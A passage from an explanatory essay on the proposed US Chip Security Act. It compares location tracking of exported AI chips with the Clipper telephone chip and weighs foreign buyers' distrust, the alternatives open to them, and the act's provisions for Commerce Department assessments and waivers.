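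The Chip Security Act was then only a proposal, so the dispute suggests that public talk of controls can raise doubts even about chips that have none. It is weaker evidence of what buyers thought, because the doubts came from a regulator, and the Chinese government had reason to steer companies towards Chinese suppliers whether or not it believed the H20 was safe. According to Faisal, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in one quarter of 2026, so some customers there were willing to buy.

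Chinese distrust would also do limited damage to the act, because the act is meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore matter more. A foreign company that bought Clipper telephones would have let the US government listen to its calls, whereas a location check discloses an address that the company has usually declared already. Chips that enforce limits would be harder to sell. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the licensing mechanism for another's chips, it might build in flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

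Supporters of the act think tracking could increase exports. CAIS Action Fund argues that without tracking, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. The act calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Export relief did little for Clipper because foreigners did not want the product, but they do want Nvidia's chips.

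### Alternatives on the market

A built-in control has a better chance of succeeding with AI chips than it had with telephones, because customers who dislike it have far fewer alternatives. Foreign customers who disliked Clipper could easily buy something else, but a customer with 10,000 tracked AI chips cannot replace them with downloaded software.

Buyers could get around the requirement with smuggled chips, older chips already abroad or Chinese chips, and these alternatives could improve. A costly or intrusive control would make each more attractive. The June text provides for this by requiring the Commerce Department to assess foreign AI chips every year. The department can waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other powers cannot deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. It must give Congress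 30 days' notice, with supporting figures.
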